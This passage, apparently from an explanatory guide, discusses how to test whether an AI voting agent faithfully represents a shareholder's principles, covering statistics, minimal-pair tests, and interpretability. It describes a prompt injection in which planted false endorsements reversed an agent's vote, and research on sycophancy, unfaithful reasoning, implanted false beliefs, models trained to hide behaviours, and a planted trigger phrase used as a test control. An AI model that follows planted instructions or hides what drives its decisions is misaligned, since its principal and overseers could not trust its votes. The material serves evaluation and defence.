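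Measuring the repeat rate precisely takes many votes. If she votes twice on 30 proposals and gives the same answer on 25, her true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%, which means the ceiling could be anywhere from 65% to 97%. She may also repeat an answer because she remembers giving it, which would inflate the rate.

### Normalised accuracy

Researchers often divide the agreement rate by the repeat rate, so that the person's own inconsistency does not count against the model, and call the result normalised accuracy. A perfect agent for Calder would score 0.90 / 0.82 = 110%, so a score can exceed 100% without any error in the calculation. An agent that scores 100% matches 82% of her recorded votes, which means that it still gets her settled view wrong on one proposal in ten.

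The best-known figure of this kind is 85%, from the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study. Their simulations ran on GPT-4o with the person's interview transcript in the prompt, and matched the person's answers to 68.85% of questions from the General Social Survey. Participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time two weeks later. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 85%, compared with 71% for simulations based on demographics.

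The team that built the panel Peng and colleagues used had reported similar results, with accuracy of 72% before normalising and 88% after. That team hadn't compared its twins with a model given only demographics. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, twins of the same people had almost no advantage over such a model.

Normalising makes every score look better, including the baselines. The results from the current version of Park and colleagues' study show by how much. The second column of figures divides the share of correct answers by the repeat rate of 79.5%. The third gives the share of the distance from the commonest answer to the repeat rate that each method covers:

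| Method | Correct | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

The share of the gap closed is more informative than normalised accuracy, because a program that knows nothing about anybody has a normalised accuracy of 75%. But it still uses the repeat rate as its ceiling, which is too low. On questions with more than two answers, a person who slips twice seldom gives the same wrong answer both times, so the ceiling can be as high as the square root of the repeat rate, which is 89% for this survey. Even the fine-tuned model may therefore have had more room to improve than the table suggests.

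The fine-tuned model in the last row learned from about a thousand people's answers to the same survey, so its result is weak support for fine-tuning Calder's agent. It shows the value of shared training data more than the value of training on one person. In the economic games for real money, the fine-tuned models missed people's choices by 0.24 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the prompted simulations. But Park and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models got their lower error by giving nearly everyone the same answer, a flaw that the average error had hidden.

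Rich personal data helped a lot in Park and colleagues' project but little in Peng and colleagues'. The most likely explanation is again how closely the questions resembled the data the model already had. Park and colleagues suggest that survey answers predict other survey answers well because both are the same kind of data. Peng and colleagues' questions came from new experiments on subjects as varied as luxury goods and privacy. The two projects also used different models, so this explanation isn't certain.

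A change between the two versions of the interview study also suggests this. In 2024, the interview was clearly better than a person's answers to the survey, personality test and games (85% against 76%, normalised). In the current version, interviews and survey answers are equally good. The newer model may explain some of the change, but the researchers also hide fewer answers now. They originally hid every answer in the same category as the question being predicted, and now hide only the answers to the questions being asked. An agent for Calder could get a similar advantage if the test proposals are too similar to her training proposals.

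Park and colleagues checked for a more obvious form of this problem, interview questions that duplicated survey questions. A model and then human reviewers screened all 54,694 possible pairs, and the researchers dropped 27 survey questions. The interviews still contained direct answers to about one in ten scored questions, which the model needed only to find in the transcript.

### How stable people's answers are

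The repeat rate of about 80% is an average over 1,052 people. In the 2024 version, the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, so someone one standard deviation below the average repeated only 73% of their answers. The most and least consistent political groups differed by about five points. Calder's ceiling could easily be several points away from any published average, so it has to be measured from her own repeated votes.

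People are less consistent over longer periods. Park and colleagues compared their results with earlier panels of the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people every two years. For 108 of the 131 questions that both covered, consistency over two weeks was higher than reliability in the panels. The same questions tended to be unstable in both, which suggests that some questions get less stable answers regardless of who answers.

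Even the two-week figure may be too high for contested votes. The survey covers political and moral attitudes, but also people's background and work, where the true answer seldom changes in two weeks, and including those questions raises the average. Choices in the money games were much less steady. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average, while guessing the average choice for each game was off by 0.28. This small gap leaves little room to show that an agent predicts a particular person's choices better than the average does.

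None of this directly measures how consistently someone votes when two principles conflict. Calder may always vote the same way on political donations but change her vote on emissions targets from week to week. The developer should calculate her repeat rate separately for routine and contested proposals. Otherwise, her consistency on routine proposals will make the ceiling for contested votes look too high.

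Bad wording can also make her answers inconsistent, because she may read the proposal differently each time. To check for this, the developer can word the same proposal in three ways and see whether her votes agree.

### What small tests can show

Suppose the agent matches Calder on nine votes out of ten. If each vote is an independent trial with the same chance of a match, a standard calculation, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true agreement rates that fit this result reasonably well. The same 90% narrows slowly as the test grows:

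| Held-out votes | Matches | Plausible true agreement rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

Match rates for groups of votes within a test are less certain than the overall rate because they are based on fewer votes. Agent B matched Calder on 16 of 20 contested votes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the test contains extra contested proposals, the developer should weight the results to reflect how often Calder meets each kind of proposal in real life. Variants of one proposal also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated proposals, since an agent that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

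The two perfect scores in the Stanford class illustrate how easily small tests mislead. An agent that votes by coin flip has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of matching all ten votes. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall and colleagues put the chance of coin-flipping agents producing the class's result at about 1 in 4,600, but they don't say how many agents they scored. With 30 agents, the chance of two or more perfect scores would be about 1 in 2,450. Their figure would be right for about 22 agents.

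Coin-flipping isn't the right comparison, though, because the agents matched their students 62% of the time on average. An agent with a 62% chance on every vote gets all ten right with probability

0.62¹⁰ = 0.0084

or about 0.8%. Among 30 such agents, the chance of at least two perfect scores is

1 − (1 − 0.0084)³⁰ − 30 × 0.0084 × (1 − 0.0084)²⁹ = 0.026

So about 2.6% of classes like this one would have two or more perfect scores by luck, assuming that all 30 agents were scored, that they were equally accurate, and that every vote was independent. The result is still surprising, but it is about sixty times as likely as it would be if the agents had voted by coin flip.

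The assumption of equal accuracy is the easiest to doubt. If half the agents had a 74% chance on each vote and the other half 50%, the average would still be 62%, but about 17% of classes would have two or more perfect scores. The result is therefore some evidence that a few agents were better than the rest, though not necessarily because of their interviews. Any agent that tends to vote yes can easily match a student who supports almost every proposal, and those matches aren't independent.

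Comparing two agents takes even more votes. Suppose that on the same 100 proposals, the fine-tuned agent matches Calder 84 times and the prompted agent 80 times. Only the proposals on which the agents voted differently help compare them. Say there are 16, and the fine-tuned agent matched Calder on ten and the prompted agent on six. Sixteen coin flips would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time, so the four-point lead is little evidence that fine-tuning helped. If the true advantage were this large, the developer would need about 770 votes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold.

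A split of 14 to 2 would suggest a real difference between the agents, since luck alone produces a split at least that uneven only 0.4% of the time. With one voter and a hundred held-out votes, the developer can detect large differences between agents but will have to treat small ones as ties.

### Judging by the outcome

The agreement rate treats every departure from the person's behaviour as a mistake. That is sensible for a yes-or-no vote but less so for a negotiation, where two quite different messages could lead to the same deal. At Google DeepMind, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed counting a representative as faithful if the group reaches an equivalent result with it as with the person. Slightly simplified, their measure is

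*D* = max over τ and *Q* of | E[*Q*(outcome with the person)] − E[*Q*(outcome with the agent)] |

Here τ is a procedure for reaching a decision, *Q* is a score for how good an outcome is for the participants, and E is the average over many runs. Because of the maximum, *D* measures the agent under the least favourable procedure and score being considered. If *D* is 0, replacing the person with the agent does not change anybody's average score, even if the agent's words are nothing like the person's.

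Jarrett and colleagues tried this on discussions in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom looked for common ground on a political question. Each person wrote an opinion, and a large model acting as mediator drafted a statement for the whole group. The participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants. For the test, the researchers kept back 330 discussions with 462 participants, so that neither the people nor the questions appeared in training.

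The representatives wrote only the criticisms. These representatives were models with 1 billion or 30 billion weights, each tested with and without fine-tuning on other participants' criticisms. The prompt contained the person's opinion on the question under discussion, and their opinions and criticisms from other discussions.

In one example, the group discussed a tax on great wealth. The real participant supported it but worried that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The small fine-tuned model wrote that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances. The large one also wrote that it agreed, but added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave.

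The researchers scored the revised statements with a payoff model, a separate language model that predicts how much each participant would agree with a text. Predicted agreement was clearly lower when representatives without fine-tuning replaced participants, but fell little or not at all with fine-tuned ones, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group. Fine-tuned models also assigned higher probability to what the participants had actually written. Models did much worse when the prompt added only the person's demographics to the current discussion than when it included the person's other opinions and criticisms.

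No participant judged a statement that their representative had helped produce. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement would be the strongest test and describe the payoff model as a stand-in for it. The model could miss the objections that make someone unusual. The comparison also appears to average gains and losses across participants, in which case a better result for one could offset a worse one for another.

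The task was also easier than Calder's, because each representative was given the person's opinion on the same question and only had to predict how that person would react to a draft. All the representatives of a given size shared one set of weights, so the study provides little evidence about training a separate model for one person. The researchers intend such models for simulating group decisions and don't advocate using them to replace the people accountable for real decisions.

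Comparing outcomes can also hide how poorly an agent represents someone. When representatives replaced only one participant, a larger model's comparison of the revised statements with the originals showed little difference between good and bad representatives. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. The differences were much clearer when representatives replaced the whole group.

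Judging the agent by outcomes also hides its errors in voting. Suppose Calder sits on a committee of nine, and the other eight members are each equally likely to vote either way. Her vote decides the result only when they split four to four, which happens 27% of the time. An agent that votes against her wishes on one proposal in five would then change about 5% of the committee's decisions. At a large company's annual meeting, her few shares would almost never change the result, so even an agent that voted at random would count as almost perfectly faithful. The agreement rate is therefore the better measure for separate votes. Outcomes matter when the agent bargains or drafts amendments, and in those cases Calder should say which results she would accept as equivalent.

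HABERMOLT, the public website where agents join debates for their users, shows how hard it is to judge outcomes without asking the people concerned. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and 140 debates. Agents propose statements that the group might support and rank them all, and a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs picks the winner. Low and colleagues tested this against nine other methods on ten debates. A judging model read each agent's profile and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a plain summary of all the opinions. They repeated the test with a second judging model:

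| Method | Preferred to the plain summary, judged by GPT-5.4-mini | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HABERMOLT's own voting | 62% | 93% |
| A summary by one model, instructed to be specific | 26% | 87% |

Low and colleagues conclude that HABERMOLT's own method represents its agents best, and both judges' ratings support that. Low and colleagues also say that agents don't recognise the specific summary as their own, but here the judges disagree sharply. Among agents with a clear preference, about three-quarters prefer the plain summary according to GPT-5.4-mini, but only about one in eight do according to Claude Haiku 4.5. Both judges rated the specific summary as the most practical basis for a policy, which suggests that making a statement more precise can reduce broad support for it.

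Both judges compared the statements with what the agents had on file, so a statement that repeated an agent's misunderstanding of its user would have scored well. The lack of revisions from users doesn't prove the agents were accurate either, because many users who never revised an opinion may never have looked. An agent's developer can use judging models to find statements worth checking, but only Calder can score how well they represent her.

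## Testing whether the agent follows principles or surface patterns

An agent can match Ruth Calder on 90% of her held-out votes while following a rule she doesn't hold, because several rules can fit her voting record and ordinary held-out proposals resemble the ones in that record. To tell the rules apart, the developer has to change proposals and test whether the agent's vote changes when a feature relevant to her principles changes, and stays the same when any other feature changes.

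Calder's own votes should decide whether the agent's vote ought to change when a proposal is altered. Removing a feature she cares about doesn't always change her vote. For example, she supports a proposal that limits a founder's power whether or not it also discloses anything, so removing the disclosure shouldn't change the agent's vote either. She may also care about something her written principles leave out, such as who sponsored the proposal. The developer should therefore ask her to vote on both the original and altered versions of a proposal, some days apart and mixed in with other proposals.

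### Five tests

| Test | Input | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out topic | Proposals on a subject that never came up in training | The agent votes as Calder does | It learned a rule for each subject, or uses the model default on new ones |
| Minimal pair | Two proposals that differ in one feature | The vote changes only if Calder's does | It ignores a feature that matters or relies on one that doesn't |
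| Rewording | The same demand in other words | The same vote | It responds to the wording |
| Conflict | A proposal that sets two principles against each other | A vote that follows her ranking, or a referral if she has none | It learned the principles without their ranking |
| Edited principle | The same proposals after a change to one principle | Only votes that depend on that principle change | The votes don't come from the stated principle |

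For the held-out topic, the developer could remove every proposal about animal testing before training, then have the agent vote on three new ones. Calder would support publishing the number of animals a company uses and oppose a ban on animal tests after 2028. She would also support requiring the company to get the other shareholders' approval before it buys a laboratory from its largest shareholder. An agent that supports all three may simply be voting out of a default sympathy for animals. The test is worth repeating with several topics because one could be unusual, though each needs a new round of training.

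*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing models on small groups of nearly identical items. One pair for Calder could be two versions of a proposal that the company must ask the other shareholders before issuing shares to its founder. The founder would have 15% of the votes in the first version and 1% in the second. Calder would support the first and oppose the second, since a founder with 1% can't sway a vote. Another pair could differ only in the sponsor's name.

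*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model, playing various Spanish voters, read the same political messages with and without a party leader's name. Naming a leader lowered support by 0.10, 0.10 or 0.19, depending on the leader, on a scale from −1 to +1. This may be accurate, since real voters also react to who is speaking. But if Calder votes the same way whoever the sponsor is, the same reaction would be a mistake in her agent.

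A rewording test should vary the whole prompt, including the order of the options. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B chose between pairs of policy proposals, with each pair shown in both orders. It picked the same proposal both times in only 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the country and the wording. One change of wording made its choices more consistent for Chile but less consistent for France and Brazil.

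Hints about who is asking can also change the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), every model's answers moved towards those of Democrats or Republicans when the prompt suggested that the person asking was on that side. The developer therefore has to keep everything else in the prompt fixed when testing one feature.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so some votes will change even when the proposal doesn't. The developer should measure this by running unaltered proposals several times. If the vote changes on 4% of reruns, a change on 4% of reworded proposals isn't evidence that the rewording affected the vote.

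The conflict test needs concrete proposals, since an agent that can recite Calder's ranking may not vote by it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that models' priorities in concrete conflicts differed from their abstract ratings, and shifted again by about as much when the prompt demanded a binding choice under time pressure. The test should therefore use new conflicts, such as a motion to bar the founding family from the chief executive's job. It should also include motions that combine disclosure with a binding target, which the agent should refer to Calder.

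To test the agent with an edited principle, the developer might narrow item 3 of Calder's text to cover founders but not funds or families. A prompted agent should then oppose the share-issue rule when the large holder is a fund, still support it when the holder is a founder, and still oppose the plastic-bottle ban. If its votes don't change, the agent is probably voting by the examples in its prompt or by default. If a fine-tuned agent has no text to edit, the developer can instead reverse the training votes that depend on the edited part of the principle and retrain the agent. This is a narrower version of the ETH Zurich test, which reversed every answer.

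### Two agents with the same agreement rate

Suppose two invented agents, C and D, each match Calder on 90 of 100 ordinary held-out votes. The developer then gives them 40 minimal pairs, and an agent passes a pair only if both its votes match hers:

| What differs within the pair | Does Calder's vote change? | Pairs | Agent C passes | Agent D passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disclosure becomes a binding demand, still titled "Report" | Yes | 10 | 9 | 0 |
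| The founder's stake falls from 15% to 1% | Yes | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| The title gains or loses the word "report" | No | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The sponsor or the company | No | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 40 | 38 | 20 |

Agent D has learned Calder's principle about large holders, but on disclosure it follows the report rule described earlier. This is why its agreement rate on ordinary proposals is as high as Agent C's. The gap on the pairs is much too large to be due to chance.

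Scoring each vote separately would have made Agent D look better, because it gets one vote right in every pair it fails. It matches Calder on 60 of the 80 votes, or 75%. The test needs both pairs where her vote changes and pairs where it doesn't. An agent that supports everything would pass every pair in which she supports both versions, but none in which her vote changes.

### When a value and a surface feature come apart

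*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in a large experiment of this kind. Each prompt showed up to 40 past choices by an imaginary user. The user always chose the option that combined one value with one trivial feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language. The rejected option combined another value, such as justice, with informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm with informal language or justice with formal language.

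The models chose the option with the user's value only 30% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. Individual models averaged from about 23% to 40%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and more examples didn't help. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the trivial features in their reasoning.

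This result is worrying for an agent that has to infer Calder's principles from her votes, but it has limits. The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so following the trivial feature wasn't strictly an error. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could match the options to their values, but they don't report how people would do on the models' task. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which have since been overtaken, and gave them examples in a prompt without fine-tuning them. The models did well when told which values were involved, which favours giving the agent Calder's principles in words.

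### Hall's two agents

Andrew Hall, one of the teachers of the Stanford class, tried something close to a minimal-pair test on his own agent. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on corporate governance. He favours transparency, distrusts concentrated power, and dislikes proposals that substitute ideology for evidence. He then gave the agent a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems.

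The agent recommended voting against, arguing that the proposal presented a contested ideological question as a matter of human rights. Hall agreed with the vote and the reasoning. The case was harder than most because two of his principles conflicted, as a report would also have increased transparency. But it was only one case, and he doesn't report how the model would have voted without his principles. He also seems to have judged the vote after reading the agent's argument, which could have influenced him.

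Hall then embedded text in the proposal that falsely claimed support from large institutions, and the agent reversed its recommendation even though the proposal still asked the same thing of Microsoft. He concludes that the agent believed the claims. He may be right, but the added text also described the proposal favourably and told the agent how to vote, so the agent could have been following an instruction. Testing a separate pair of proposals for each element would show which mattered. Hall notes that current models often recognise such text as an attack, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

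His second agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, was instead prompted with the principles of the proxy adviser ISS. With the right prompt, its votes matched ISS's on over 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Hall appears to have found that prompt by testing different versions on the same 35 proposals, which would make the figure too optimistic. He also doesn't report, for comparison, how often an agent that always voted the same way would have matched ISS.

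A much larger comparison found less agreement. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) had a model apply ISS's guidelines to shareholder proposals. The model agreed with ISS on about 74% of more than 5,000 proposals from 2009 to 2021, according to *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor*, a summary from the corporate governance research network ECGI. The model agreed more often where the guidelines were explicit than where they called for judgement. The difference from Hall's figure could come from the models, the prompts or the choice of proposals.

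Hall found that small changes to his prompt, such as shifting the emphasis from long-term shareholder value to accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed the agreement rate. But those are different principles, so a good agent should vote differently after such an edit. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning would be a fairer test of whether the agent is fragile.

The ISS agent was harder to sway than the same kind of model without the ISS instructions. But although the agent, like ISS, opposed a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity efforts, it reversed its vote when Hall added one passage presenting the subject as a priority for institutional investors. He acknowledges that the passage would look out of place in a real proposal.

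Neither agent was fine-tuned, so the experiments can't show whether training on votes teaches principles or surface patterns, or whether a trained agent would resist false endorsements better than a prompted one. Training might help if it made the agent's principles firmer, but it might hurt if endorsements happened to match the person's votes in the training record. Hall suggests that software should warn users when a small change of framing reverses a recommendation. Calder's agent could do this by reading each proposal before voting, both as written and with every claim about who supports it removed, and referring the vote to her if the two versions lead to different votes.

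### What the agent's reasons prove

An agent's stated reason for a vote is evidence about its principles only if the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the vote.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering would acknowledge the influence of hints added to 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. The short explanation Calder receives could therefore leave out an influence that appears in the agent's notes, so the developer should keep both.

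These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect. Whether a model mentions an influence can also depend on how the influence is presented. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), for example, a model's answer followed the user's political leaning, but its reasoning mentioned the leaning only when the prompt stated it explicitly.

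A more practical question is whether the agent's reasons help anybody predict its next vote. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

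If a predictor gets 80% of the agent's votes right without the agent's reasons and 86% with them, the reasons remove 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the errors, which is the gain. In the study, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They were only about two to four points lower when another model wrote the explanations for the same answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any sensible explanation, though a model's own explanations do appear to contain a little information about its behavior that other models can't infer.

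The gain was smallest, at 6.0%, on moral dilemmas, the questions in the study most like votes on principle. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle supported driving on both times, so something else must have decided at least one of the choices. Between 5% and 15% of all explanations misled every predictor.

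*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found, with human participants and judging models, that the benefit also depends on which similar questions the researchers choose. Calder's developer should use pairs of proposals that matter to her.

The developer can also ask the agent which edit to a proposal would reverse its vote, then make the edit and see whether the vote changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming edits that changed their own decisions. Prompts that guided models with a rationale produced edits that looked more sensible to people but changed the decision less often. A convincing answer from Calder's agent would therefore be weak evidence until the developer had tried the edit.

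The evidence closest to her case comes from fine-tuned models. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 decision-makers, each with random weights for five attributes of something they were buying, such as a flat's ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each one, without including the weights in the training data. Afterwards, the weights implied by the model's new choices correlated at .84 with the intended ones. The model's reports of how heavily it weighed each attribute correlated at .54 with the weights it actually used.

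Fifty choices were enough for the model to learn a decision-maker's weights quite well, but it could describe them only roughly. The choices were consistent and always listed the same five attributes, which makes them much easier to learn from than shareholder proposals. Further training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlation for the other half to .74. Nobody knows Calder's exact weights, but a developer could train her agent to report on invented voters and see whether its reports about her also improve.

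Given these results, it makes sense to treat the agent's stated reason as a prediction of how it will vote on related motions. If the agent says it opposed a motion because packaging is a business choice, the developer can rewrite the motion to be about information instead of packaging and see whether the vote changes.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it reads. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from those numbers, for example, whether a proposal requires disclosure. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it to vote. Agent D could well represent disclosure internally and still vote by the word "report". To test whether the agent uses the information, the developer would have to alter the numbers along the direction the probe found and check whether the vote changes.

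In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights, or training on 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true. They then tested whether the model applied the claim in related tasks and kept to it when challenged, and used probes to check whether it represented the claim internally as it represents true statements.

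The prompted model used the false claims in its work but often gave them up when another model argued against them. The model trained on documents mostly kept them through four rounds of debate, except for claims that contradicted basic science. Ordinary probes classified most of the claims as true under both methods. A stricter probe could distinguish many of the document-trained claims from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved those claims, because the probe might have detected the style of the training documents.

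A developer could run the same kind of debate with Calder's agent by having another model argue for the plastic-bottle ban over several turns. The agent should hold its position unless the argument raises something that matters under her principles. The results don't show how it would do, since they concern facts and documents rather than values and votes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) adds that behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model believes something or is going along with what it was told. For voting, the difference matters only if an agent that is going along stops doing so in an unfamiliar situation.

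Two other methods might point to problems the developer hadn't thought of. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) found that comparing models' internal numbers was a better way to predict how training on one value would affect others than comparing written descriptions of the values. For Calder, this might show in advance that training on one principle will weaken another. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. They present it as a proof of concept.

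Audits of models with known hidden behaviours give some idea of how well such tools work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different openings of text, raised this to 58.0%. The three best tools that worked through text all did better than any tool that used the model's internal numbers.

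Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Audits of the conversation-trained models succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average when the models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment. Calder's agent also learns from examples, but nobody would train it to hide its rules. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models often confessed readily before they were trained in concealment, so it is worth asking the agent directly. They also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. All these success rates could be measured only because the researchers knew what there was to find.

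### A planted pattern as a control

The same idea can test the tests. If Calder's agent passes everything, it may have learned her principles, or the tests may be too weak to catch a surface pattern. To tell which, the developer trains a second model on a record with a pattern planted in it:

1. A colleague picks a harmless phrase, such as "in the coming year", and doesn't tell the person who will run the tests.
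2. The colleague writes a version of the record in which the vote is "for" whenever the phrase appears and "against" otherwise. The phrase appears in the right places often enough that about 90% of the votes still match Calder's.
3. The developer trains a model on this record in exactly the same way as the real agent.
4. The colleague confirms that adding the phrase to a new proposal changes the model's vote.
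5. The tester runs all five tests on both models without knowing which is which.

Step 4 matters because the model might not have learned the planted pattern. Without this check, if the tests found nothing, the colleague couldn't tell whether they had missed the pattern or the model had never learned it.

It is also useful to train a third model on a record where the phrase and Calder's true votes always go together. This resembles Ashkinaze and colleagues' design, but uses fine-tuning instead of examples in a prompt. Testing the model on cases where the two are separated would show whether this model and this training method favour the principle or the phrase when the record is consistent with both.

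The tester's minimal pairs may well miss the planted phrase, since nobody listed it as a feature to vary. Free rewording is more likely to catch it, because it would often remove the phrase by accident. Planting several kinds of pattern, such as a sponsor, a length and a sentence structure, would let the tester roughly estimate how often the tests detect them.

That rate determines how much a pass is worth. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the real agent follows a surface pattern, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch 60% of planted patterns, a pass lowers the chance to

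(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

If the tests catch 95% of planted surface patterns, a pass lowers the probability that the agent is following such a pattern to about 5%. Real patterns may be subtler than planted ones, in which case both figures are too optimistic.

### What a full pass would establish

If an agent passes all five tests, and the tests catch the control, the results show that its votes depend on the same features as Calder's across the subjects and wordings tested. That is much stronger evidence than a 90% agreement rate, and probably enough to let the agent cast routine votes with referrals and audits in place. But even with a perfect score on 40 pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%.

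Passing these tests would not show that the agent holds her principles in any deeper sense, or that it reasons as she does. A large enough collection of surface patterns could produce the same votes on every proposal the developer wrote. Passing also would not show how the agent handles proposals that sponsors write to exploit it, unless the tests included similar attempts, and sponsors can keep inventing new ones. The results would apply only to the agent tested, so the developer would have to run the tests again after another round of corrections or a change of the underlying model.
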